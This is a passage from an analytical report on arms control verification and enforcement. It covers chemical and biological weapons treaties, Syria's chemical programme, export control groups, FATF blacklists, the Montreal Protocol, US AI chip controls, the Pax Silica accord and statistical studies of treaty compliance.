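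No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is known to have requested a challenge inspection by late November 2026, more than 29 years after the treaty took effect. In the early years the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations without requesting one. Members have good reasons to hold back. A request reveals some of what the accuser knows, and perhaps how it knows it. The accused state may be able to remove the evidence in the four or five days before inspectors gain access, and an inspection that found nothing would then seem to clear it. It can also retaliate by asking to inspect one of the accuser's military bases. The Council can make a government pay for an inspection it judges abusive. And the first request will seem more hostile the longer the procedure goes unused.

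### Trade secrets and trade penalties

Chemical companies took part in trial inspections during the negotiations and advised on the rules. When inspectors take a sample at a plant, they usually analyse it on site with an instrument set to recognise only chemicals relevant to the treaty, so the rest of the company's recipe stays hidden. The OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) explains that the organisation needs a strict policy on confidential information because its verification is intrusive.

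Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are one of the better answers to the trade-off between transparency and security, because an inspector only needs to know whether a listed chemical is present and can find out without learning much else. Governments have nonetheless been reluctant to trust inspectors with their secrets. American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples abroad for analysis. If every member did the same, the right to a challenge inspection would do little to deter or expose violations.

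The Chemical Weapons Convention also gave companies a commercial reason to want their governments to join. Since 2000, members may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, and they may export Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members only with a certificate stating how the buyer will use them. In 1997 the American chemical industry's trade association warned that failure to ratify could cost the industry up to $600 million a year in sales. That was only about 1 per cent of the industry's exports, and the estimate came from a lobby, but it gave senators a business reason to support the treaty, which they approved five days before it took effect.

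The trade rules resemble the penalties on outsiders that Barrett and Nordhaus recommend. The treaty also took effect only after 65 states had ratified it, so the first members did not have to restrict their trade with most of the world. Membership grew from 87 states when the treaty took effect to 193. The trade rules don't explain all of this growth, since most of those states had no chemical weapons and gave up very little by joining.

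### Destroying the declared stockpiles

Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and by July 2023 they had destroyed all of it under inspection. Albania missed its 2007 deadline, reportedly because an incinerator burned out. Russia and the United States, the two large possessors, missed the final deadline of 2012 and finished in 2017 and 2023. Other members asked them for more reports but imposed no penalties. That response fits Chayes and Chayes's view of compliance, because the delays came from cost, engineering and local objections to incinerators, and neither government seemed to be trying to keep the weapons.

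The Chemical Weapons Convention has eliminated more of a declared arsenal under inspection than any other treaty. But that arsenal includes only what governments admitted to having, and Syria disclosed only part of its programme.

### Syria

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the next month, under American and Russian pressure and to avert air strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships had carried them out of the country by mid-2014, during the civil war, and other states destroyed them.

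Inspectors have raised 26 issues with Syria's chemical weapons declaration since 2014, and only seven had been resolved by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved. So inspectors could tell early on that the declaration was wrong, but for ten years they could not establish what was missing.

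Meanwhile the gas attacks continued, many of them with chlorine. An OPCW fact-finding mission could determine whether an attack had happened, but it had no authority to say who was responsible. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint OPCW-UN team to identify those responsible. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including one with sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and blamed Islamic State for others. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate.

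In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to create their own attribution team, which no single state could veto. This revived the investigations but split the membership. Russia rejected the team as illegitimate and exploited complaints by two former inspectors about the OPCW's report on a 2018 attack at Douma. The team nevertheless concluded in 2023 that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped the chlorine there.

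The response to these findings was slow. In 2020 the team held the Syrian air force responsible for three attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* records that the Executive Council then approved a decision by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions. Syria had 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and did nothing. In April 2021 the members suspended its voting rights, the first time they had done so to any state, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Losing those rights can't have mattered much to a government fighting for its survival.

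The United States had responded more forcefully by bombing Syria in 2017 and again, with Britain and France, in 2018. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three governments should have asked for a challenge inspection in 2018 instead. A request would have had a stronger legal basis than the strikes, but the inspection might well have found nothing. OPCW inspectors had visited one of the bombed research centres twice in 2017 without reporting a violation. Reports of gas attacks became rare after the 2018 strikes, though by then the government had also retaken most of the suburbs it had been attacking.

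A change of government opened Syria to inspectors, much as defeat in war had opened Iraq. Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new authorities invited inspectors in. From March 2025 OPCW teams visited more than 20 sites, interviewed former weapons experts and received boxes of documents. In May 2026, after 14 months of work with the government's cooperation, they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets that inspectors had failed to find for a decade.

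The OPCW's work in Syria remained difficult even with a willing host government. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo that Syria had reported to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Inspectors left the country for several weeks in spring 2026 because of threats during the regional war. In September 2026, Syria's representative told the Security Council that Israeli attacks had at times halted the work completely (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026).

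Attendees at the same meeting heard that Syria had declared another production plant and two storage sites in June, and that inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August. The bombs were empty, but they were the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under verification since 2014. In November Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile, according to the state news agency report *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026).

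The Executive Council restored Syria's rights in July 2026, although the OPCW had reported in May that Syria had completed none of the measures members demanded in 2020. Members had originally insisted that Syria complete them all first, but in November 2025 they authorised the Council to consider progress instead. This change was sensible, since the original condition would have punished a cooperative government for its predecessor's lies. Money may now be a bigger problem. Koblentz (2026) warns in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. The trust fund for the OPCW's Syrian missions should cover 2027, but Syria's own teams also need help.

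### Russia and Sudan

Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons stockpile in September 2017. Less than six months later, someone used a Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, to poison the former spy Sergei Skripal in England, and Britain blamed Russia. In February 2026 five European governments said that Russia had poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs. Laboratory tests can identify a poison but not who administered it, so the accusation also relies on Navalny having died in a Russian prison.

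FDD (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank in Washington, argues that Russia has faced no meaningful penalty through the OPCW. *The Unravelling of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026), a CBRNe World article based on an interview with the weapons scholar Milton Leitenberg, accuses Russia of deliberately undermining the organisation. Russia did lose its seat on the Executive Council in a 2023 election, which was embarrassing but not much of a deterrent. It is also unfair to expect the OPCW's verification system, which was built to count tonnes of nerve agent, to find the few grams needed for an assassination.

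In the latest case, The Washington Post reported that Sudanese authorities had secretly stockpiled chlorine weapons, tested chlorine bombs and drawn up a list of targets. Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026) reports that by November some OPCW members had asked Sudan for an explanation under Article IX, which also provides for challenge inspections. The OPCW offered Sudan technical help to investigate. Sudan sat on the Executive Council while the Council examined the allegations. According to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (2026), Sudan will lose its seat in May 2027.

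### Why the biological treaty has no inspectors

Negotiators separated biological from chemical weapons around 1970 because a biological ban looked easier to agree on. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and American planners doubted that they had much military use, so a ban without inspectors seemed to risk little. The Soviet Union would not have accepted inspections on its territory, and British officials thought inspections could not work because a small laboratory with ordinary equipment can grow a dangerous microbe.

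A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of a violation can consult that state or complain to the Security Council, where five states have a veto. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, alleging that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation. Since 1987 members have also promised to exchange information each year about high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks and defence research, but many send nothing and nobody checks the reports that are submitted.

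The Soviet Union exploited the lack of inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. Shortly after signing the treaty, it set up Biopreparat, which developed weapons as well as making vaccines and other civilian products. The Soviet biological weapons programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a leak but could not prove it, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson found the meat explanation plausible after talking to Soviet doctors. Meselson did not get to Sverdlovsk until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. His team showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on a single day.

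A defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, described Biopreparat to the British in 1989. Under pressure, Moscow let American and British experts visit four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. The hosts had cleaned up and kept some rooms closed, but the visitors saw enough equipment unsuited to civilian work to convince them that the programme was offensive. Inspectors with a legal right to investigate the 1979 outbreak might have exposed the programme much earlier. They might equally have spent years arguing over access, as Russia and the two Western governments did in the 1990s over Russia's military laboratories.

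### The collapse of 2001

The Soviet revelations and the Gulf War persuaded members to look at verification again. In 1992 and 1993 a group of experts studied 21 possible measures and concluded that some, used together, could help. Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth, had a text of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories and production plants. It would also have let a new organisation visit some of the declared sites at random, and allowed investigations of suspicious sites and outbreaks.

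In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention and said that no redrafting could save it. It argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, because a fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a government can clean it before inspectors arrive. Supporters replied that the protocol was never supposed to prove innocence. Declarations would give analysts something to compare with their intelligence, and a cheat would have to keep a false story consistent for years.

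Iraq provides some support for this reply. UN inspectors found that it had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrient medium used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed, and that 17 tonnes were unaccounted for. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. But those inspectors had much stronger powers than the protocol offered, and the American delegation had itself helped weaken the protocol's provisions for visits.

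US officials also feared that inspectors might learn secrets, such as which diseases American soldiers had no protection against, from a visit to a biodefence laboratory, or how a drug company makes a valuable product. Supporters pointed to managed access and to chemical weapons inspectors' good record of protecting secrets. That record is only partly reassuring, because chemical inspectors only have to look for substances on a list, whereas in biology the microbe or production process can itself be the trade secret.

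In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small germ plant from commercially available equipment and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials called both projects defensive. The plant supported the American claim that such facilities are hard to detect. But other governments would have been alarmed to find similar work in Iran, and that is a good reason to make states declare their biodefence programmes.

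The last main objection concerned trade. Iran and several other developing countries wanted the protocol to restrain the Australia Group, an informal forum where states coordinate controls on chemical and biological exports. American officials thought the text would put those controls under constant pressure. The protocol's defenders answered that it left export decisions to each government. The concern about pressure was reasonable, but a treaty that asks poorer states to accept inspections has to offer them something in return.

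The United States was probably right that random visits would rarely catch a secret programme, but its case against investigations on request was weaker. The other members could have gone ahead without the United States but chose not to. In December 2001 Washington proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the members suspended their review conference for a year. They then settled for annual meetings with no power to negotiate a protocol.

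### New talks and an AI proposal

In December 2022, members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen it, putting compliance and verification on the agenda for the first time in two decades. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that delegates at the group's ninth session, in August 2026, made progress on a body to review new science but still disagreed about technology transfers. Some states wanted easier access, while others wanted to keep the right to refuse transfers. Delegates had five negotiating days left to finish recommendations in seven areas for a review conference in 2027.

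The final session opened on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates in a video message that the treaty still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The group works by consensus, so a single government can block its recommendations.

President Trump surprised the UN General Assembly in September 2025 by promising to lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. The Carnegie Endowment examined the opening this might create after decades of US opposition to verification. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, an article on The Trench, a specialist blog about chemical and biological weapons, found little substance in the proposal. Guterres's message suggests that the proposal had not changed the convention itself 14 months later.

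AI could plausibly help to sort through scientific papers, purchases, shipping records and satellite pictures. But if ten of the world's 10,000 relevant laboratories were doing illegal work, a system that flagged 90 per cent of those and only 1 per cent of the rest would flag nine guilty laboratories and about 100 innocent ones. Inspectors would have to visit them to tell which were which, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Governments would also have to trust whoever trained the system and chose its data.

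### Screening DNA orders

Some companies that sell made-to-order DNA to laboratories already do a narrower kind of monitoring. They compare each order with the known sequences of dangerous microbes and toxins, and check who the customer is. If an order matches, a specialist asks what the DNA is for, since many people who study dangerous viruses are developing vaccines. The company can then refuse the order or report it to the authorities.

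Unlike the treaties, DNA synthesis screening monitors individuals and can stop them before they act, including a lone attacker whom the risk of exposure would not deter. It does much less to stop governments, which can make their own DNA.

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, has said that its members account for about 80 per cent of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. They screen orders voluntarily, so each bears a cost that competitors can avoid. A 2024 American framework tried to correct this by telling federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework and add ways to enforce it. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening a legal duty. Such rules work like the chemical treaty's trade restrictions, because suppliers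 that don't screen lose customers.

Screening also faces the trade-off between transparency and security. A drug company may not want anyone to read its orders, and a detailed list of dangerous sequences could be misused. Some systems encrypt both the order and the list before comparing them, so the supplier learns whether there is a match but little else.

Benchtop synthesisers let laboratories make their own DNA, so there is no supplier to check the order. Governments could instead require the machines' manufacturers to vet buyers, build in screening, keep records of use and track changes of ownership. Only a few companies make these machines, so regulators would have fewer firms to watch than they do now. Inspectors in Iran took a similar approach when they monitored the workshops that made centrifuge parts. But companies with commercial secrets may object to machines that send data to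 outsiders, and the rules will be much harder to introduce once thousands of laboratories own machines without these controls.

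## The record of supplier groups, blacklists and trade penalties

Governments have tried to control dangerous technology by restricting its export since the early Cold War. In 1949 the United States and its allies created CoCom, a committee that kept military and dual-use goods from the Soviet bloc. Members could export the most sensitive items only if every other member agreed (Ford, 2022, *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World*). Each government could therefore veto some of its competitors' sales, a power no supplier group gives its members today.

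Four groups now do most of this work.

| Group | Founded | What prompted it | What it covers | Members in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | India's nuclear test of 1974 | Nuclear material, plants and related dual-use goods | 48 |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Iraq's use of chemical weapons | Chemicals, microbes and equipment | 42 states and the EU |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | The spread of missiles able to carry nuclear weapons | Missiles, drones and their parts | 35 |
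| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | The closure of CoCom in 1994 | Conventional arms and dual-use goods | 42 |

### From an order to a refusal

Suppose a trading company in a country outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group orders a machine for winding carbon fibre from a German manufacturer. Such machines make gas cylinders, but they can also make rotors for uranium centrifuges. They are on the group's common list of controlled goods, so the manufacturer must apply to the German government for an export licence. Officials check who the buyer is, whether the stated use makes sense and what German intelligence knows, and they refuse the licence. Germany then notifies the other members. If the trading company tries an Italian manufacturer next, Italy is supposed to consult Germany before approving the sale.

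If Germany refused to export a machine and another member sold it instead, Germany would lose the sale and the buyer would still get the machine. The nuclear, chemical and missile groups all have a rule against undercutting a refusal in this way, but Wassenaar lets its members approve a sale that another has refused. For the more sensitive goods, they have to tell the other members afterwards.

None of the groups has inspectors to find out whether Italy examined the order carefully or where the machine ended up. Their rules are political promises that members write into their own laws, so a national court can jail an exporter, but the group cannot punish a government. Each group also needs all its members to agree before it can change its list or admit a new member.

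### Competitors with a common interest

Commercial rivalry troubled the nuclear group from the start. In June 1975, soon after the suppliers began meeting secretly in London, West Germany agreed to sell Brazil reactors together with enrichment and reprocessing technology, despite American objections. In 2001 Russia shipped fuel to an Indian power station and faced no penalty, although nearly all the other members had told it that the sale would break the group's guidelines.

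Even CoCom, whose members had vetoes and a common enemy, could not stop companies from cheating. In the early 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. The paperwork described simpler machines, and Japanese officials accepted it. CoCom learned of the sale from a whistleblower.

Ford, a former American non-proliferation official, thinks the nuclear and chemical groups have lasted because even bitter rivals can agree that they don't want more states to have such weapons. He points out that the groups began during the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow agreed on little else. Members also learn about suspicious buyers from each other's refusals, and they have a say over the lists that their companies must follow. The record doesn't show how much proliferation the groups have prevented,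 since they keep refusals confidential and nobody knows what the refused buyers would have built.

A determined buyer can also go to a country outside the group. In 2003 American and European authorities stopped a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. The network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had ordered the parts from a factory in Malaysia, which was not a member and had no comprehensive export control law. The next year UN Security Council Resolution 1540 required every state to adopt export controls, but the committee overseeing compliance was given no inspectors and no power to impose penalties.

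The missile group has a similar problem with drones. Its members have a strong presumption against exporting any missile or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. China never joined, and it sold armed drones to Middle Eastern states that the United States had turned down, so the United States lost sales without keeping armed drones out of the region. In 2020, after failing to persuade the other members to relax the rule, the United States announced that it would treat slower drones less strictly.

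### The exception for India

In 1992 the nuclear suppliers agreed to sell reactors and fuel to states outside the five recognised nuclear powers only if those states accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it could not qualify. In 2005 President George W. Bush offered it civilian nuclear trade anyway. His administration wanted India as a partner against a rising China, and American, French and Russian companies hoped to sell it reactors.

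India agreed to put 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards, which left eight free to produce material for bombs. When the United States asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from its rules, Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members that resisted. India repeated its voluntary promise not to test, the United States pressed the holdouts hard, and they gave way on 6 September 2008. The group's consensus rule lets any member block a change, but a small state has to be willing to anger a superpower to do so.

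Supporters of the exemption could say that inspectors gained access to reactors they had never seen, and that India had not spread its technology to others. But the exemption made the rule less credible. The superpowers had long made separate deals to persuade reluctant states to give up nuclear weapons, as in Verdier's model, but India got its deal while keeping them. In 2010 it emerged that China would build two more reactors in Pakistan, which had no exemption. China argued that the reactors were covered by a contract that predated its joining the group in 2004. Other members doubted this but could not stop the sale. China has since blocked India from joining the group, on the ground that India is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

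### Russia inside Wassenaar

CoCom's members closed it because an alliance against Moscow seemed out of date. They replaced it with the looser Wassenaar Arrangement, which named no major power as a target and admitted Russia. Ford argues that this design suited a period when the great powers were not competing. Major powers may all want to keep nuclear weapons from a newcomer, but each wants advanced electronics and sensors for its own forces.

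After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it used the consensus rule to block many proposed additions to Wassenaar's lists. Some other members then adopted matching controls under their own laws, covering items such as quantum computers and equipment for making advanced chips. In September 2024 the United States began waiving its licence requirement for exports of many of these goods to countries with equivalent controls. Governments that adopted the controls thus gained easier trade for their companies, a benefit much like the club goods in the theory of commitment.

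Ford had recommended something similar in 2022, proposing smaller groups of like-minded states alongside the existing ones, and controls based on the destination country as well as the type of item. Such a group can act without Russia's consent, but it gives up the chance of holding Russia to a common rule, which was already small by then.

### How banks enforce a blacklist

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) relies on a stronger incentive, access to the world's banks. The G7 countries founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about 40 members, and regional bodies apply its 40 recommendations to more than 200 countries and territories. The recommendations include requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. Since 2012 they have also covered the financing of weapons proliferation.

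Officials from other countries review each state's laws, visit it for two weeks or more and interview regulators, police and banks. They judge whether the laws meet the recommendations and whether the system works in practice. A state that does badly usually gets a year to improve. If it doesn't improve enough, FATF puts it on a public "grey list" with an action plan, and removes it only after another visit confirms the changes. A separate blacklist covers the worst cases, which in late 2025 were North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

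FATF does not ask banks to apply extra checks to every customer from a grey-listed country, but many do so anyway. Suppose a bank earns $1 million a year by handling dollar payments for a bank in a listed country. If it sees a 1 per cent chance each year of a $200 million fine for letting criminal money through, the expected fine is $2 million a year, so it closes the account. Banks have reason to fear such penalties, since HSBC paid American authorities $1.9 billion in 2012 after weak controls let Mexican drug cartels launder money through it.

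FATF's threat is more credible than most trade penalties because a bank that closes a risky account is protecting itself. FATF therefore does not have to persuade each government to accept the losses from punishing a neighbour. In the ten-state example, exclusion stopped working once three members kept trading with the state that had left.

Pakistan shows what pressure from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) can achieve. In June 2018 FATF put the country on its grey list of states with weak controls on money laundering and terrorist financing, and it eventually gave Pakistan 34 tasks. Pakistan had several times detained and released Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, but in February 2020 a court convicted him of financing terrorism. Pakistan left the list in October 2022. It was also under other pressures, including its need for foreign loans, and a country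 can pass laws and stage prosecutions without changing its policy towards militants. FATF found in 2022 that far more countries had adequate laws than had effective systems.

Political power also limits how FATF uses the lists. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but did not blacklist it, despite Ukraine's repeated requests. North Korea has spent more than a decade on the blacklist while expanding its nuclear arsenal. The lists work best on governments that need foreign banks and have no strong objection to the changes FATF wants.

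### The ozone treaty and the missing CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. From 1990 its members stopped importing CFCs from non-members, and later they stopped exporting CFCs to non-members and restricted products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. The treaty took effect only after states responsible for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so outsiders faced a large closed market from the beginning. South Korea, a large exporter of manufactured goods, joined in 1992.

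The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that used little CFC ten extra years to comply. China and India still refused to join until the richer members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to pay for the switch to substitutes. When Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss its deadline, the other members gave it aid and limited its exports, and Russia closed its last CFC plants in 2000. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

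The task was also unusually easy. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and some of them, including DuPont, could sell the substitutes. American officials estimated that the United States would gain from cutting its own use even if no other country did, mainly through fewer cases of skin cancer. In the terms of the ten-state example, each large country gained more from its own restraint than it lost, which is rarely true when a state gives up a weapon.

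Governments reported their own countries' production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, and all production should have stopped by 2010. In May 2018, scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US agency NOAA reported that the amount in the air was falling much more slowly than it should have been. After 2012, emissions were about 13,000 tonnes a year higher than before. Leaks from old foam and refrigerators could not easily explain the rise, so someone was probably making the gas again.

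Measuring stations on islands in South Korea and Japan recorded higher concentrations of CFC-11 when the wind came from eastern China. Researchers ran weather models backwards to trace an emissions increase of about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly to Shandong and Hebei provinces, and published the result in 2019. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found Chinese foam makers who openly said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper. China inspected thousands of firms and prosecuted some of them. Global emissions fell from about 69,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2018 to 52,000 in 2019.

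The timing suggests that exposure worked, although China also had domestic reasons to act against illegal factories. But the gas had been leaking for about five years before anyone reported the problem, and it took another year to find out where much of it came from. Measurements from the stations could not account for the whole global increase, because few stations were close enough to other industrial regions to detect emissions there.

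### What weapons regimes could borrow

The Chemical Weapons Convention already restricts trade with non-members, as the Montreal Protocol does. The Protocol's grace period for poorer countries is harder to copy, because a country that makes CFCs for ten more years only delays the ozone layer's recovery a little, while a country allowed ten more years of work on a weapon might finish it. A treaty could ban the weapon at once and give poorer members extra time only for administrative work, such as building a laboratory register or training licensing officials. A fund could also pay for this work, which would avoid rewarding states for getting close to a bomb.

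Air monitoring does not need permission from the monitored state and reveals none of its military plans, so in Coe and Vaynman's terms it raises the chance of detection without giving a rival any advantage in a war. A form of it exists for nuclear activity, because underground tests can leak radioactive xenon and separating plutonium releases krypton-85. But a small laboratory can grow a microbe, and a computer can run a program, without releasing anything a distant station could identify.

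FATF-style reviews would suit export controls well. Reviewers could rate how each country licenses and checks sensitive sales, and publish the results, which Resolution 1540 does not provide for. But a low rating would need consequences. Banks enforce FATF's lists because nearly all of them need dollars and fear fines from American regulators. Insurers, shipping lines or chip makers might do the same for a weapons regime if they faced similar fines. That would put pressure on careless governments and smugglers' middlemen, but a major power that wants the weapon could accept the losses, as Russia and North Korea have accepted financial isolation.

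### American chip controls

Very few firms carry out the critical steps in making advanced AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The rules also covered chips made abroad with American technology, so the government could restrict TSMC's sales without waiting for an international agreement.

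The original rule covered chips that reached set thresholds for both computing power and the speed at which they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 exchanged data at the threshold of 600 gigabytes a second, so the company made the A800 for China, a nearly identical chip that exchanged data at 400. Washington changed the thresholds a year later to cover the A800. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023, after months of American pressure. ASML had a lot to lose, because China accounted for almost half of its machine sales in early 2024.

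Smugglers use front companies and resellers in third countries to evade American export controls on AI chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that they brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024. At the time, one American export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia. The controls still had some effect. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on chips, not a lack of money.

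American policy has been unstable. A rule of January 2025 would have set chip quotas for most of the world, but the Trump administration cancelled it that May. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to China if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue. China can also retaliate, a possibility Nordhaus excluded from his model of a club. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, which many electronic products need. It suspended them weeks later as part of a truce in which Washington also suspended an export rule.

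These controls punish China but are not tied to any agreed rule. The United States has not offered to lift them if China limits dangerous AI work or admits inspectors, so they give China no reason to do either. The United States could still offer to lift them in a future negotiation, but that offer will be worth less as Chinese companies learn to make better chips.

### The San Francisco Declaration

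In December 2025 the United States began to organise friendly states around the same supply chain, in an initiative called Pax Silica. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* noted that India was not in the original group. India was among the governments that signed a further accord, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, on 15 November 2026.

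*US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (Times of Oman, 2026), a wire report based on a State Department press release, lists ten signatories: the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Some coverage mentioned nine. *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (박, 2026), a Korean report that draws on the Financial Times, leaves out Singapore.

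The signatories promised to protect "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure". Sensitive technologies include goods, software, knowledge and manufacturing capacity that could give a hostile actor a military or intelligence advantage. Critical infrastructure covers ports, energy networks, communications and digital platforms. The declaration also calls for each country to enforce its own policies more strongly. Times of Oman describes five proposed working groups, on subjects from innovation policy to security.

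In return, members hope for technology and investment. The original *Pax Silica Declaration* says that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, but this does not oblige any member to sell it. The State Department announced in March 2026 that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this money Congress had approved or the department had spent.

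The November accord is weaker than any of the four supplier groups in at least one respect. 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a report from a Chinese news site, notes that the accord has no common list of controlled technology and no binding joint limits on exports to China. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), it creates no automatic tariffs, trade bans or treaty-like obligations. Published accounts describe no inspectorate, no duty to report refused sales and no penalty for a member that ignores its promises. A member that let restricted chips through to China would be more at risk of penalties under American export law than under the accord.

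The closest thing to monitoring is a planned system for checking cargo, starting in Panama. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, announced it in June and called the initiative "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy", as IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026) reported. The system would verify shipments cryptographically, use AI to compare manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, and speed approved cargo through customs. Washington offered up to $50 million for it, but as of 17 November Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the contract or started work.

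Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, suggests that tracking cargo in real time could help enforce export controls on AI chips. Tracking might catch a shipment that leaves its declared route, but it would not show what a buyer does with the chips after delivery. The Pax Silica signatories have not agreed to limit or reveal their own AI development. Their declaration protects a lead over rivals, as CoCom did. China's foreign ministry responded that countries should not form closed and exclusive circles in AI, 观察者网 reported.

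By June 2026 Pax Silica had 24 member countries, as well as the EU and Taiwan, but Bean found few tangible results and warned that the effort would suffer if partners saw no clear benefits. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported days before the signing that European governments also objected to vague definitions and feared for their freedom to regulate. Helberg expected Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands to sign soon afterwards. Dutch participation matters most for controlling chip production, since no other country can supply ASML's most advanced machines.

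## Statistical studies and laboratory experiments on compliance

Governments choose which treaties to join, which makes a treaty's effect hard to measure. Suppose that 80 of 100 states have no interest in a weapon and the other 20 want it. A treaty banning the weapon attracts 76 of the uninterested states and 4 of those that want it, without changing any state's plans. If half of the states that want the weapon in each group then start building it, 2 of the 80 members will do so (2.5 per cent), compared with 8 of the 20 non-members (40 per cent). Someone comparing these rates would wrongly conclude that membership makes a state 16 times less likely to start a weapons programme.

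Researchers could avoid this selection problem if a lottery decided which states joined, but no government would agree to that. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that governments hide the information that would help. A state that wants a bomb has good reason to conceal its intent. Some governments also inherit a treaty from predecessors with different aims, and it may restrain them even though they would never have signed it.

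### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Before 2016, 13 statistical studies had examined whether NPT members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Six found that they were, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for selection into the treaty.

The study treated each country in each year as a separate case and estimated how likely it was to have ratified the treaty, given its circumstances. It then matched members with non-members that had a similar estimated likelihood of joining. In the matched sample, the estimated probability of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members, a nearly sixfold difference.

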